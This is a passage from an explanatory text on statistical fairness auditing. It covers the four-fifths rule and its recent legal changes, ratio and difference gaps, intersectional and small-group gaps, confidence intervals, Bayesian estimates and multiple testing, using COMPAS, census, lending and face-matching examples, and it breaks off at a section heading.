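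The laboratory set no maximum size for a gap. It counts a system as equitable if performance does not vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if the variation makes no practical difference to the people concerned. Applying the last test requires knowing who those people are, because a false match may make a suspect of somebody in the database without affecting the unknown person in the photograph. The Home Office replied that it had procured a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*.

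### The four-fifths rule

The best-known cut-off for a ratio comes from American employment law. Under the four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the cut-off of 0.8.

A panel of 32 professionals drew up the 80% rule for California's Fair Employment Practice Commission in 1971. Four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted it in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The choice of 80% was arbitrary, and courts have questioned it since the 1980s. The Guidelines allow a smaller gap to count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice.

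Failing the test is not in itself illegal. The rule is part of disparate impact doctrine, which can make an employer liable for a practice that looks neutral but falls more heavily on one group. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, where an employer required a school diploma or an intelligence test though neither had much to do with the job. Today, a worker must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can respond that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

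The rule's official standing has weakened a great deal since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability. The order could not change statutes or court precedents. The Justice Department went further in June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and push employers towards decisions based on race.

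Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The department could keep the results and risk a lawsuit, or discard them because of the race of those who passed. On the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, disparate impact should serve only to detect probable intentional discrimination, and tests should be presumed job-related. A ratio well below 0.8 would then matter little unless the test was irrational or arbitrary. *Griggs* supports the opposite view, since the Court held that a lack of discriminatory intent does not excuse such a practice.

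The opinion does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. Federal agencies have nevertheless begun to act on it. The government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations in July 2026. The EEOC's own repeal had reached White House review by October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027, and that the repeal would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. No final rule had been reported by early December 2026.

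Much research uses the rule where this legal basis does not apply. In lending, for instance, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) notes that the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not adopt the rule, then uses 0.8 as a convention for loan models.

### A ratio of 0.8 is not a difference of 0.2

Some papers turn the four-fifths rule into a limit on differences. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, describe it as a threshold of 0.2 for the difference between a group's selection rate and everyone else's. This is a different test. A ratio below 0.8 means that the gap is more than a fifth of the higher rate, so the size of gap that breaks the rule depends on that rate:

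| Higher selection rate | Gap that breaks the four-fifths rule |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 20 points |
| 50% | More than 10 points |
| 10% | More than 2 points |
| 2% | More than 0.4 points |

Suppose an employer hires 10% of the men who apply and 5% of the women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.5, which clearly fails the ratio test, but the difference is only 0.05, which easily passes the difference test. An employer that hired 19% of the men and none of the women would also pass the difference test.

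Because no rate exceeds 100%, a gap of more than 20 points is always more than a fifth of the higher rate. The difference version is therefore never stricter than the original, and it is far weaker when an employer selects a small share of applicants.

Narla uses another common convention, that a difference below 0.1 is broadly acceptable. This convention is more lenient than the four-fifths rule when the higher rate is below 50% and stricter when the higher rate is above 50%. For example, rates of 90% and 78% fail it because they differ by 0.12, but they pass the four-fifths rule because their ratio is 0.87.

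### More than two groups

With more than two groups there are several gaps, so an auditor who wants a single figure has to combine them or pick one. The example here uses an invented population of 1,000 people, of whom 469 are selected, and gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Group | People | Selected | Rate | Gap from the rest | Gap from the average | Size-weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
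| A | 600 | 300 | 50% | +7.8 | +3.1 | 4.65 |
| B | 300 | 135 | 45% | −2.7 | −1.9 | 0.81 |
| C | 80 | 32 | 40% | −7.5 | −6.9 | 0.60 |
| D | 20 | 2 | 10% | −37.7 | −36.9 | 0.75 |

The largest pairwise gap is the highest rate minus the lowest, here 50% − 10%, or 40 points. No two groups differ by more than this, but the gap would still be 40 points if group C's rate fell from 40% to 15%. Splitting a group can increase the largest gap but never reduce it, because a group's rate is an average of the rates of its parts. An audit that uses finer categories therefore tends to report a larger gap than one that uses broad ones.

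The largest gap can also depend on a few people. In Narla's test data from COMPAS, which had seven Asian defendants and one Native American, one model's largest gap in selection rates was 86 percentage points. Leaving out groups of fewer than 30 people reduced it to 36.

Comparing each group with everyone outside it gives one gap per group, which makes it easier to see who is affected. An auditor can also compare each group with the whole population, including the group itself. The two are linked by

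gap from the average = (1 − w) × gap from the rest

where w is the group's share of the population. For group D, w is 0.02 and the two gaps are nearly the same. For group A, w is 0.6, so the gap from the average is only 40% of the gap from the rest. Ferrara and colleagues say that the choice usually makes little difference, particularly for small groups. It makes a large difference for a group that is most of the population.

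The last column multiplies the size of each group's gap from the rest by w, a method that Ferrara and colleagues attribute to Kearns and colleagues. Over 1,000 people, group D's 0.75 points equal 7.5 people, which is how many more of its members would have to be selected to match the rate for everyone else. For group B the figure is 8.1 people. Ranking B slightly above D makes sense if the aim is to find where the most people lose out.

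For a member of group D, however, weighting makes no sense. D's selection rate is about a fifth of everyone else's, yet its weighted gap is smaller than B's and far smaller than that of the favoured group, A. Gohar and Cheng, whom Ferrara and colleagues quote, object that weighting may leave small subgroups unprotected even when they are treated very unfairly. For example, a group that is 2% of the population can never have a weighted gap above 0.02, so with a limit of 0.05 it would pass even if the system rejected all its members and accepted everyone else. Weighting discounts a small group's gap just as much when the evidence is strong, although the usual argument for weighting is that rates in small groups are noisy.

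### Two rates in one figure

Equalized odds compares both true positive rates and false positive rates, so it produces two gaps even when there are only two groups. These can be summarized by the larger gap, which shows the worst violation, or by their average, which shows the typical one. Suppose one model has a gap of 20 points in true positive rates and none in false positive rates, while another has a gap of 10 points in each. The average is 10 points for both models, so it treats a harm that falls entirely on actual positives as equivalent to one spread across actual positives and actual negatives. The larger gap is 20 points for the first model and 10 for the second.

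Signed gaps can also cancel when averaged. In the COMPAS data, the true positive rate is 19.7 points higher for black defendants than for white defendants, and the false positive rate is 21.4 points higher, so the average gap is 20.6 points. The false negative rate contains the same information as the true positive rate, but it is 19.7 points lower for black defendants, so averaging its gap with the false positive rate gap gives only 0.8 points. An auditor could report either number as the average gap in COMPAS's error rates. Dropping the signs before averaging gives 20.6 points in both cases.

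With three or more groups, the largest gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate may come from different pairs of groups. For example, group A might have the lowest true positive rate and group C the highest false positive rate. The combined figure then shows that a disparity exists but not which group is worse off.

### Parity by sex and by race but not by both

A system can have equal rates for women and men, and equal rates for black and white people, while treating black women very differently from black men. Suppose there are 100 people in each combination of race and sex:

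| Selected | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| White | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| All | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |

In this example, black women and white men are only a third as likely to be selected as black men and white women. Separate audits by race and by sex show no gap, because each race and each sex combines a group with a high rate and a group with a low one, and the averages are equal. Weighting by group size would not reveal the disparity either if the limit were 0.1. The selection rate for black women is 26.7 percentage points below the rate for everyone else, but they are a quarter of the population, so their weighted gap is 0.067.

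Real data are unlikely to balance so neatly, but averages can still hide most of a gap. These are the false positive rates from the police face-matching test at a threshold of 0.80:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| All | 3.8% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The false positive rate of 5.5% for black subjects combines very different rates for women and men. Women's rate was 2.3 points higher than men's overall, but 9.5 points higher among black subjects. Among Asian subjects, men had the higher rate, although the National Physical Laboratory found that this difference was not statistically significant. Black men had a much lower false positive rate than Asian men in this test, though the totals for each ethnic group might suggest the opposite.

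The laboratory also checked which groups the best false matches in the database belonged to. At a threshold of 0.70, if police searched equally often for people from all six combinations, black women would make up 37% of these false matches and white men 4%. If searches instead followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales, the same software would give 9% for black women and 29% for white men. These shares depend on the mix of people police search for as well as the software's error rates, so they cannot replace the rates in the table.

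### A Lending Club model that reached parity

An auditor who watches only the size of a gap may miss what happened to the rates behind it. Narla trained models on loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, to predict which borrowers would default. The comparison was between income groups. A software tool then adjusted the models by choosing separate decision thresholds for each group so that the rates of predicted default would be equal. The results for one model, which used a method called gradient boosting, were:

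| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default rate, lowest income quarter divided by highest | 2.778 | 0.973 |
| Largest difference between any two quarters | 2.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Borrowers predicted to default | Under 4% in every quarter | About 40% in every quarter |

Measured by the ratio, a nearly threefold disparity against the poorest borrowers disappeared. The adjusted model achieved this by flagging about 40% of borrowers at every income level, not by flagging fewer of the poorest. Only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted, so at least half of the people it flagged would have repaid. If a lender refused everyone the model flagged, borrowers at every income level, including the poorest, would be far worse off than before.

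Equal rates do not require such a high level, since flagging 2% of every quarter would also have met the requirement. Part of the increase comes from a change in how the thresholds were chosen. The original model used the software's standard threshold, while the tool chose thresholds that gave equal weight to accuracy among defaulters and accuracy among people who repaid. Narla did not test this new objective without the fairness requirement, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

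An auditor using the difference would not have adjusted the model in the first place, because the original gap of 2.4 points was well within the 0.1 convention. Actual defaults were 1.44 times as common in the lowest quarter as in the highest, so the original model did exaggerate a real disparity, but it flagged very few people.

A ratio between two chosen groups can miss gaps involving other groups, as it did for logistic regression, a simpler model. The ratio between the lowest and highest quarters went from 1.832 to 0.992, almost perfect parity, while the largest difference between any two quarters rose slightly, from 1.8 to 1.9 points. At a ratio of 0.992, the lowest and highest quarters differ by less than one point, so the larger gap must involve at least one of the middle quarters.

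Loans to farm businesses produced a similar result. The ratio between partnerships and corporations went from 0.653 to 1.042, but the largest difference between business types grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points. The model's predicted default rate rose from about 2% for each type to between 16% and 19%, when the actual rate was 5%. Printing each group's predicted rate and the actual default rate next to the ratio would have exposed the problem in both sets of loans.

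## Sampling error, small groups and undefined rates

All the gaps so far were calculated from samples. Data on another year's defendants or borrowers would have given slightly different counts, and so a different gap, even if the classifier and the population had stayed the same. This variation hardly matters with thousands of people in each group, but with twenty it can create a large gap or hide one.

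### Observed fractions and the probabilities behind them

COMPAS's false positive rate of 44.8% for black defendants is exact for the people in the file, but beyond them it is only an estimate of the probability that the tool flags a black defendant who will have no new arrest. This probability is also called the expected rate, because the observed fraction would approach it as more defendants of the same kind entered the file.

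A fairness criterion can refer to the observed fractions or to the underlying probabilities, and it can hold for one but not the other. Suppose two groups have 100 actual positives each, and a tool has a 60% chance of detecting each one. Equal opportunity holds exactly for the probabilities, but the two observed true positive rates will be identical only about 6% of the time and will differ by 5 or 6 points on average. In the COMPAS file, the two observed false positive rates can be equal only at 0% or 100%, because their denominators, 1,795 and 1,488, have no common factor greater than 1.

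Observed rates can also be equal when the underlying rates differ. If each group has ten positives, a tool that detects a positive with a probability of 40% in one group and 60% in the other will find exactly five in both groups about one time in 25. An auditor who looked only at the fractions would then report that the groups had equal detection rates.

### The standard error of a rate and of a gap

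The standard error measures how far an observed rate typically falls from the probability it estimates:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the observed rate and n is the denominator of that rate, not the size of the group. For a false positive rate, n is the number of actual negatives, and for PPV it is the number of people flagged. Because the standard error is proportional to 1/√n, halving it takes four times as many people in the denominator.

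For the gap between two separate groups, the squared standard errors add up:

SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

More data about group A cannot push this below SE_B, so the group with the smaller denominator usually sets the limit.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. Over many repeated samples, about 95% of the intervals made this way contain the true gap. If the interval excludes zero, the gap is statistically significant at the 5% level. Here are the results for the counts that ProPublica published, with one row for the file as Barenstein corrected it:

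| Gap, black minus white | Denominators | Gap in points | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 1,795 and 1,488 | 21.4 | 1.6 | 18.2 to 24.5 |
| NPV | 1,522 and 1,600 | −6.1 | 1.7 | −9.4 to −2.9 |
| PPV | 2,174 and 854 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 0.0 to 7.7 |
| PPV, corrected file | 1,774 and 679 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 to 10.4 |

The gap in false positive rates is more than 13 times its standard error, so sampling error cannot explain it. The PPV gap narrowly misses statistical significance, because the lower end of its confidence interval is below zero (−0.03 points).

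That does not show that the two PPVs are equal, which Northpointe's defence requires. A gap of 7.7 points is as far from the estimate as a gap of zero, so it fits the data equally well. In the corrected file, which has fewer people, the gap is larger and its interval excludes zero.

If an auditor of the original file used the group sizes, 3,696 and 2,454, as n instead of the numbers flagged, the interval for the PPV gap would run from 1.3 to 6.3 points, and the auditor would wrongly report a significant difference.

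Many published audits give no intervals. Smith and colleagues wrote their software partly because similar R packages gave only point estimates. Their hospital example, which tests a model on 1,076 patients, shows how much intervals can add. The model's false negative rate was 24 points lower for women than for men, with an interval from 9 to 39 points, so the direction of that gap is fairly certain. PPV was only 4 points lower for women, but the interval for that difference runs from 21 points lower to 13 points higher. The model flagged few patients of either sex, so it is hard to tell from these data whether its flags are equally reliable for both.

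### Errors that the interval leaves out

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. In ProPublica's original file, the overall rate of new arrests is 45.1%, with an interval of about 44% to 46%. Barenstein's correction removed people who should not have been in the file, and the corrected rate is 36.2%, far outside that interval. Collecting more data in the same way would have narrowed the interval without correcting the rate.

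Wastvedt and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated an audit with uncertain group labels. Raising the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the sampling error but did not change the bias from the labels. They think sampling error will probably outweigh this bias in very small groups.

The formula also assumes that results are independent. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) includes an audit of a model that predicts hospital readmission among people with diabetes. The true positive rates for two racial groups are calculated from 43 and 31 readmissions. If both rates were near 50%, the interval for the gap would extend about 23 percentage points either way. That interval is too narrow because the readmissions came from only 38 and 24 patients, and two stays by the same patient provide less information than two stays by different patients.

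Geographic clustering can cause similar problems. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) simulated cities in which the decision system was fair but outcomes clustered in certain areas for harmless reasons. A test that ignored the clustering flagged 15.9% of these cities as unfair, while a test that allowed for it flagged 5.3%, close to the usual 5% false-alarm rate. However, a model flexible enough to account for every harmless cluster also absorbs part of the pattern of where the protected group lives, so it can miss real unfairness.

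### How many people a precise answer takes

Intervals for error rates narrow slowly as the sample grows because so few people enter each rate's denominator. In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) simulated two groups, the smaller with 20% of the people. The base rate was 20% in both groups, and the true positive rates were 95% and 90%. Estimating this gap of 5 percentage points to within one point, with 95% probability, took at least 96,000 people with known outcomes.

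Only 4% of the 96,000 people, or 3,840, are both in the smaller group and actually positive. If that group has the 90% rate, the standard error of the gap is about half a point, and 1.96 standard errors come to one point. By the same reasoning, reducing the margin of error on COMPAS's gap in false positive rates from about 3 points to one would take about ten times as many defendants.

Most research datasets are far smaller. Ji and colleagues used test sets of 40 to 13,730 people. When they drew samples of 50, 100 or 200 people from four such datasets, many estimated gaps in true positive rates were two or three times the true gap. A fair number had the wrong sign, so an auditor with such a sample could name the wrong group as disadvantaged.

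### Bayesian estimates

The standard error fails badly when an observed rate is 0% or 100%. Suppose a tool detects all three of the actual positives in a small group. Then p(1 − p) is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though three people are too few to establish that the true rate is 100%.

A Bayesian estimate avoids this by starting from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each value of the rate is before anyone looks at the data. Ji and colleagues use a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. If s of n people are successes, the updated distribution (the posterior) is a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1:

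rate ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s)

For s successes in n cases, the mean of the posterior is (s + 1)/(n + 2), as though the auditor had added one imaginary success and one failure. For three out of three, the mean is 80%, and the middle 95% of the distribution, called the credible interval, runs from about 40% to 99%. To estimate the gap between two groups, the auditor draws a rate at random from each group's posterior, subtracts one from the other, and repeats this many times. The distribution of these differences approximates the posterior for the gap. Statisticians call this method beta-binomial.

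The method describes the uncertainty accurately but does little to reduce it. To reduce it, Ji and colleagues also use people with known scores but unknown outcomes. They use the people with known outcomes to estimate, separately for each group, how often people with a given score turn out to be positive. They then use these estimates to assign everyone else a probability of being positive. A flagged person with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a true positive and 0.3 of a false positive.

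The table gives the average error, in points, for one type of model, a small neural network. The true gap is the gap in the whole test set.

| Gap between women and men | Known outcomes | Observed fractions | Beta-binomial | Adding people without outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, US census incomes | 10 | 19.7 | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| Accuracy, US census incomes | 1,000 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| TPR, COMPAS data | 200 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
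| TPR, German credit | 200 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The gain is large when few outcomes are known and small when a thousand are known. In the German data the extra people made the estimate worse, but that comparison favours the observed fractions, because the 200 people with known outcomes were most of the 334 used to define the true gap.

Ji and colleagues describe a trade-off between variance and bias. People with known outcomes add a lot of noise but no bias. Including people with unknown outcomes adds little noise, but it introduces a bias that persists if the learned link between scores and outcomes is wrong. With 100 known outcomes, the 95% intervals for the accuracy gap by race in the census data contained the true gap 92.3% of the time, so they were slightly too narrow.

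The method also assumes that people with and without known outcomes come from the same population. This is clearly false for a lender's accepted and refused applicants, so the method cannot correct for outcomes that are missing because the lender refused the loan.

### A test that adapts to the size of the group

Ferrara and colleagues combine the two approaches in a single test for a gap in selection rates between a group and everyone outside it. The test works as follows:

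1. Count the people selected and not selected, inside the group and outside it. This gives four cells.
2. If every cell contains at least 30 people, divide the gap by its standard error and compare the result with a normal distribution. This is a Wald test.
3. If any cell contains fewer than 30, use a Bayesian estimate. A flat Dirichlet prior, the extension of the beta distribution to more than two categories, adds one imaginary person to each cell. A computer then draws many possible sets of cell proportions from the posterior and calculates the gap for each.
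4. Report a violation if the 95% interval excludes zero.

For the group's own rate, step 3 amounts to the beta-binomial method. The cut-off of 30 is a common rule of thumb, and changing it barely affects the results. Across all groups and 20 random splits of the census data, the test found 1,159 violations with a cut-off of 1, 1,098 with 10 and 1,097 with 30. The extra violations at very low cut-offs come from Wald tests on tiny groups.

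The intervals for four groups in the census data, again in points, show what goes wrong in such cases. The model predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The last column uses the bootstrap, which draws new random samples from the observed people and recalculates the gap for each one.

| Group | People | Wald | Bayesian, flat prior | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 | −20.4 to −19.2 |
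| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 | −20.3 to 7.3 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 | −17.8 to −11.8 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 | −13.0 to −9.8 |

The Wald interval for the two girls is the narrowest in the table. The model predicted a low income for both, so their rate is 0% and the interval wrongly suggests that there is no sampling error. The bootstrap has the same problem, because resampling two low-income predictions can only produce low-income predictions. For the group of 1,522 people, the intervals from all three methods agree.

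Under the flat prior, the group's selection rate is as likely to be above 50% as below it, although the model gives a positive prediction to only about a fifth of everyone else. As a result, the Bayesian interval for the two girls does not contain the observed gap of about −20 points. Ferrara and colleagues also tried priors based on the training data, one of which gave an interval of −24.0 to 1.4, which seems more sensible. The test finds no violation with either prior, but auditors of very small groups should report which one they used.

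#### Groups too small for any finding

Some groups are so small that even the worst possible treatment would not be significant. Ferrara and colleagues worked out how many negative predictions it takes to show that a model puts a group at a disadvantage. The answer depends on how common negative predictions are overall:

| Negative predictions overall | Needed in a group of 10 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 |
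| 40% | 8 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | Impossible: the group needs at least 35 people, all predicted negative |

The last row is based on the chance that everyone in a group is rejected. If a fair system rejects 90% of people, it has a 2.5% chance of rejecting everyone in a group of 35 (0.9³⁵). That chance is higher in a smaller group, so rejecting everyone in it does not show that the system is unfair. This problem affects employers and colleges that select few applicants. Error rates require an even larger group, because only its actual positives or actual negatives count towards the 35.

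In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Ferrara calls this range of sizes a "no-power zone". If a test finds no violation there, that does not show the system is fair, because the test could not have detected a violation.

A fixed limit on the gap does no better in small groups, because it ignores sampling error. Ferrara and colleagues split the COMPAS data at random 20 times and compared their test with a fixed limit of 10 points. For one small group, the gap exceeded the limit in about half of the splits, while their test gave the same result in all of them.

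### Many groups at once

An audit that covers many groups and reports the largest gap will usually overstate it. If a tool has 80% accuracy in each of ten groups of 50 people, each observed accuracy has a standard error of 5.7 points. The largest gap is between the groups whose observed accuracies happen to be highest and lowest, and on average it will be about 17 points, although the true gap is zero. With only two such groups, the average gap would be about 6 points.

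Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this problem affects every common way of summarising gaps across groups that they examined. For the variance of the groups' rates, a measure of how spread out they are, they could calculate the exaggeration exactly:

expected variance of the observed rates = variance of the true rates + average squared standard error

The remedy is to estimate the last term and subtract it. The usual bootstrap does not help because it starts from rates that are already too spread out and adds a second round of sampling error, so its intervals often miss the true value. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the error twice when they use the bootstrap. In the census data, the uncorrected measures showed significant differences between groups, but the corrected measures did not.

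Dropping small groups also removes much of the exaggeration. In Narla's COMPAS model, it reduced the largest gap from 86 points to 36. But Lum and colleagues object that leaving these groups out of the audit may further marginalise people who are already marginalised.

*KAISEN* (2026), a medical audit, compared error rates across groups for models that predict 16 diseases. The average gap was largest, at 0.703, when groups combined race with type of insurance. The researchers had planned significance tests only for the 15 single attributes, so they describe this figure without claiming it as a finding. Among those 15, the size of a gap was only a loose guide to its significance, and a gap of just 0.185 by food security was significant for all 16 diseases.

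Testing many groups also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, each test of a fair system has a 5% chance of producing a significant gap. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Splitting the Broward County defendants by six race categories and two sexes, and testing four rates for each group, would require 48 tests. Two or three would probably be significant even if every true gap were zero.

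The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 48 tests, an auditor would require a result that chance produces about 0.1% of the time. This controls false alarms but makes real gaps in small groups even harder to detect. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a line of research on finding unfairly treated groups among a large number of groups. The size-adaptive test also needs such a correction because it applies the 5% level to each group separately.

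Choosing the groups and measures in advance, and reporting all of them, guards against deliberately selective reporting. Someone who tries 48 comparisons can make a fair system look unfair by publishing only one that shows a significant gap, or make an unfair system look fair by publishing only those that don't.

### Zero denominators and accidental perfection

A rate has no value when its denominator is zero. If a tool flags nobody in a group, the group has no PPV, and if nobody in the group is actually positive, it has no true positive rate. Ji and colleagues had to leave two comparisons by race out of their true positive rate results because some groups contained no positives. Recording 0/0 as 0% would create a gap between groups that the data don't support, and recording it as parity would hide the lack of evidence. With a flat prior, a Bayesian estimate of the missing rate has a mean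 of 50% and a 95% interval from 2.5% to 97.5%, which reflects the absence of data.

How often this happens depends on the measure. Brzezinski and colleagues studied this by listing every possible result of an audit of 56 people in two groups. Each result is a set of eight counts that add up to 56, and there are 553,270,671 such sets. For each set, they calculated the gap between the groups on six measures, then compared results with different shares of positives and different group sizes. The most extreme shares were 1 in 28 and 27 in 28, which leave two people in the rarer class or the smaller group.

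| Gap in | Few distinct values | "Perfect" score more likely | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or selection rate | Never | Hardly changes | Only if a group is empty |
| TPR | When positives are very rare | When positives are rare | When positives are rare or one group is tiny |
| FPR | When negatives are very rare | When negatives are rare | When negatives are rare or one group is tiny |
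| PPV or NPV | When either class is very rare | When either class is very rare | When one group is tiny |

If each group has one actual positive, its true positive rate can only be 0% or 100%. The gap between the groups is then −100, 0 or 100 percentage points, and it is zero in two of the four possible results. If each group has 14 actual positives, the gap is zero in only 15 of the 225 possible results. A zero gap in true positive rates is therefore weak evidence of fairness when positives are rare. Gaps in PPV and NPV have a further drawback, because they are not evenly spread around zero when the groups differ in size.

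Brzezinski and colleagues tested this in practice by training six kinds of classifier on samples of 1,100 people from the census data, varying the share of positives from 1% to 99%. Gaps in accuracy and selection rate were the most stable. Gaps in true positive rates became erratic when positives were rare, and gaps in predictive values were even more erratic. At 1%, a sample had 11 positives, so a test set containing a third of the sample had only three or four. The relative size of the two groups had much less effect than the share of positives.

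Stability alone is not enough reason to prefer accuracy. The gap in accuracy between groups is stable partly because it hardly responds to how the tool treats the few people who are positive. For example, when 1% of people in each group are positive, a tool that labels everyone negative is 99% accurate in both groups, and the gap is reliably zero even though the tool misses every positive person.

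A common objection to the enumeration is that it treats every table of results as equally likely. Every table in which a classifier is right more than half the time has a counterpart in which it is wrong more than half the time, so nearly half of the 553 million tables describe a classifier worse than a coin toss, which nobody would knowingly use. Brzezinski and colleagues reply that their approach needs fewer assumptions, that the standard for a good enough classifier varies, and that even good classifiers can be mostly wrong for a while after conditions change. They accept that using only 56 people may exaggerate how often undefined and perfect results occur.

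The reply is only partly convincing. Equal weights are an assumption, equivalent to a flat Dirichlet prior over the eight cells, so the study's probabilities are a poor forecast of how often an auditor will see a perfect score. But the objection does not affect the findings about which values are possible. For example, with one actual positive in each group, the gap in true positive rates has three possible values, however likely each one is.

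### Significant gaps and gaps worth acting on

In a large enough sample, almost any gap is statistically significant. If a tool selects 50.0% of one group and 50.2% of another, with a million people in each, the gap is nearly three standard errors from zero, but few people would redesign a system over 0.2 percentage points. The size-adaptive test also has this weakness, because it checks only whether the gap differs from zero. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) notes that most existing tests do the same, and that they also assume a fixed dataset. An auditor who checks the results every week and stops at the first significant gap will get false alarms far more than 5% of the time, so continuous monitoring requires tests designed for it.

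*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether the gap between groups exceeds a size that the auditor has agreed in advance to tolerate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the gap in false positive rates in COMPAS is clearly too large, since its interval begins at 18.2 points. The interval for the PPV gap runs from 0.0 to 7.7 points, so the data cannot show whether that gap is within the tolerance. A plain significance test would have reported the PPV gap only as "not significant". The paper distinguishes certifying a violation, which requires strong evidence, from screening for possible violations, where requiring equally strong evidence would miss too many real problems.

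Ji and colleagues propose a similar summary, the probability that a model is "practically fair", meaning that the gap between groups is smaller than a chosen limit. Using 20 known outcomes, they estimate an 87% probability that the accuracy of one bank's marketing model differs by less than 2 percentage points across age groups.

Verdicts near a limit can also change for reasons unrelated to sampling. *Same Model, Different People* ran the same models under different numerical settings, which changed some predictions slightly. With a limit of 0.05 on the gap, these differences changed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose intervals contained the limit and none of the 43 whose intervals excluded it.

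*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proposes a rule for choosing among four responses to a gap: change the model, collect more data, monitor the gap, or do nothing for now. The rule uses the size of the gap, the probability that it exceeds a limit that matters, the width of the interval and the number of actual positives in the smaller group. The level of evidence it requires depends on the downsides of acting and of waiting.

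They applied the rule to 38 audits of standard research datasets. Judged by the size of the gap alone, 32 called for changing the model. Under the new rule only 8 did, while 20 of the other 24 called for more data and 4 for monitoring. In simulations, where the true gaps were known, the rule also made fewer mistakes:

| Rule | False alarms | Missed bias | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap only | 37.4% | 16.1% | 1.195 |
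| Confidence interval only | 22.7% | 44.8% | 1.624 |
| Fan and Wang's rule | 3.7% | 4.8% | 0.966 |

Relying on the interval alone gave the highest weighted error, because it missed so much real bias. Fan and Wang chose the weight for each kind of mistake, and other weights could change the ranking. The 38 real audits cannot confirm the rule, since nobody knows which of those models needed changing.

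The rule performed worst where serious bias was very rare. In those cases, the calibrated version acted too slowly, and its loss was 54.5% higher than that of the best possible rule. Fan and Wang suggest pooling data from elsewhere, deliberately sampling more people from the group, or acting as a precaution when waiting would do too much harm.

For very small groups, precaution may be the only realistic option on that list. Broward County's file includes two Asian women from two years of scores, and at that rate the county would need about 30 years to score 30.

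## Why the criteria conflict when base rates differ

ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias because its error rates were unequal, while Northpointe used the same kind of table to defend it, citing its nearly equal predictive values. In its July 2016 reply, Northpointe said of the error rates that "this pattern does not show evidence of bias". ProPublica reviewed the reply and stood by its findings.

That September, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, came down on Northpointe's side, though they said they were not advocating COMPAS. They took 5,278 black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and compared rearrest rates among people with the same risk label. They also counted medium and high scores together as positive and calculated the usual rates:

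| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, low score | 35% | 29% |
| Rearrested, medium score | 56% | 53% |
| Rearrested, high score | 75% | 73% |
| PPV | 65% | 59% |
| NPV | 65% | 71% |
| FPR | 42% | 22% |
| FNR | 28% | 50% |

The first five rows roughly support Northpointe, and the last two support ProPublica. Flores and colleagues objected that the error rates depend on merging three risk levels into two. If only high scores count as positive, the false positive rates fall to 14% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. But the ratio between the rates rises from 1.9 to about 2.9, so this split does not remove the disparity.

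They also used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together affect the odds of rearrest. Among defendants of the same score, age and sex, the odds were 1.09 times as high for black defendants, not a significant difference. Because the regression adjusts for age and sex, it does not directly test whether a score means the same for both races. In the table, black defendants have the higher rearrest rate at every score level, by 6 percentage points among people with low scores.

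### Chouldechova's identity

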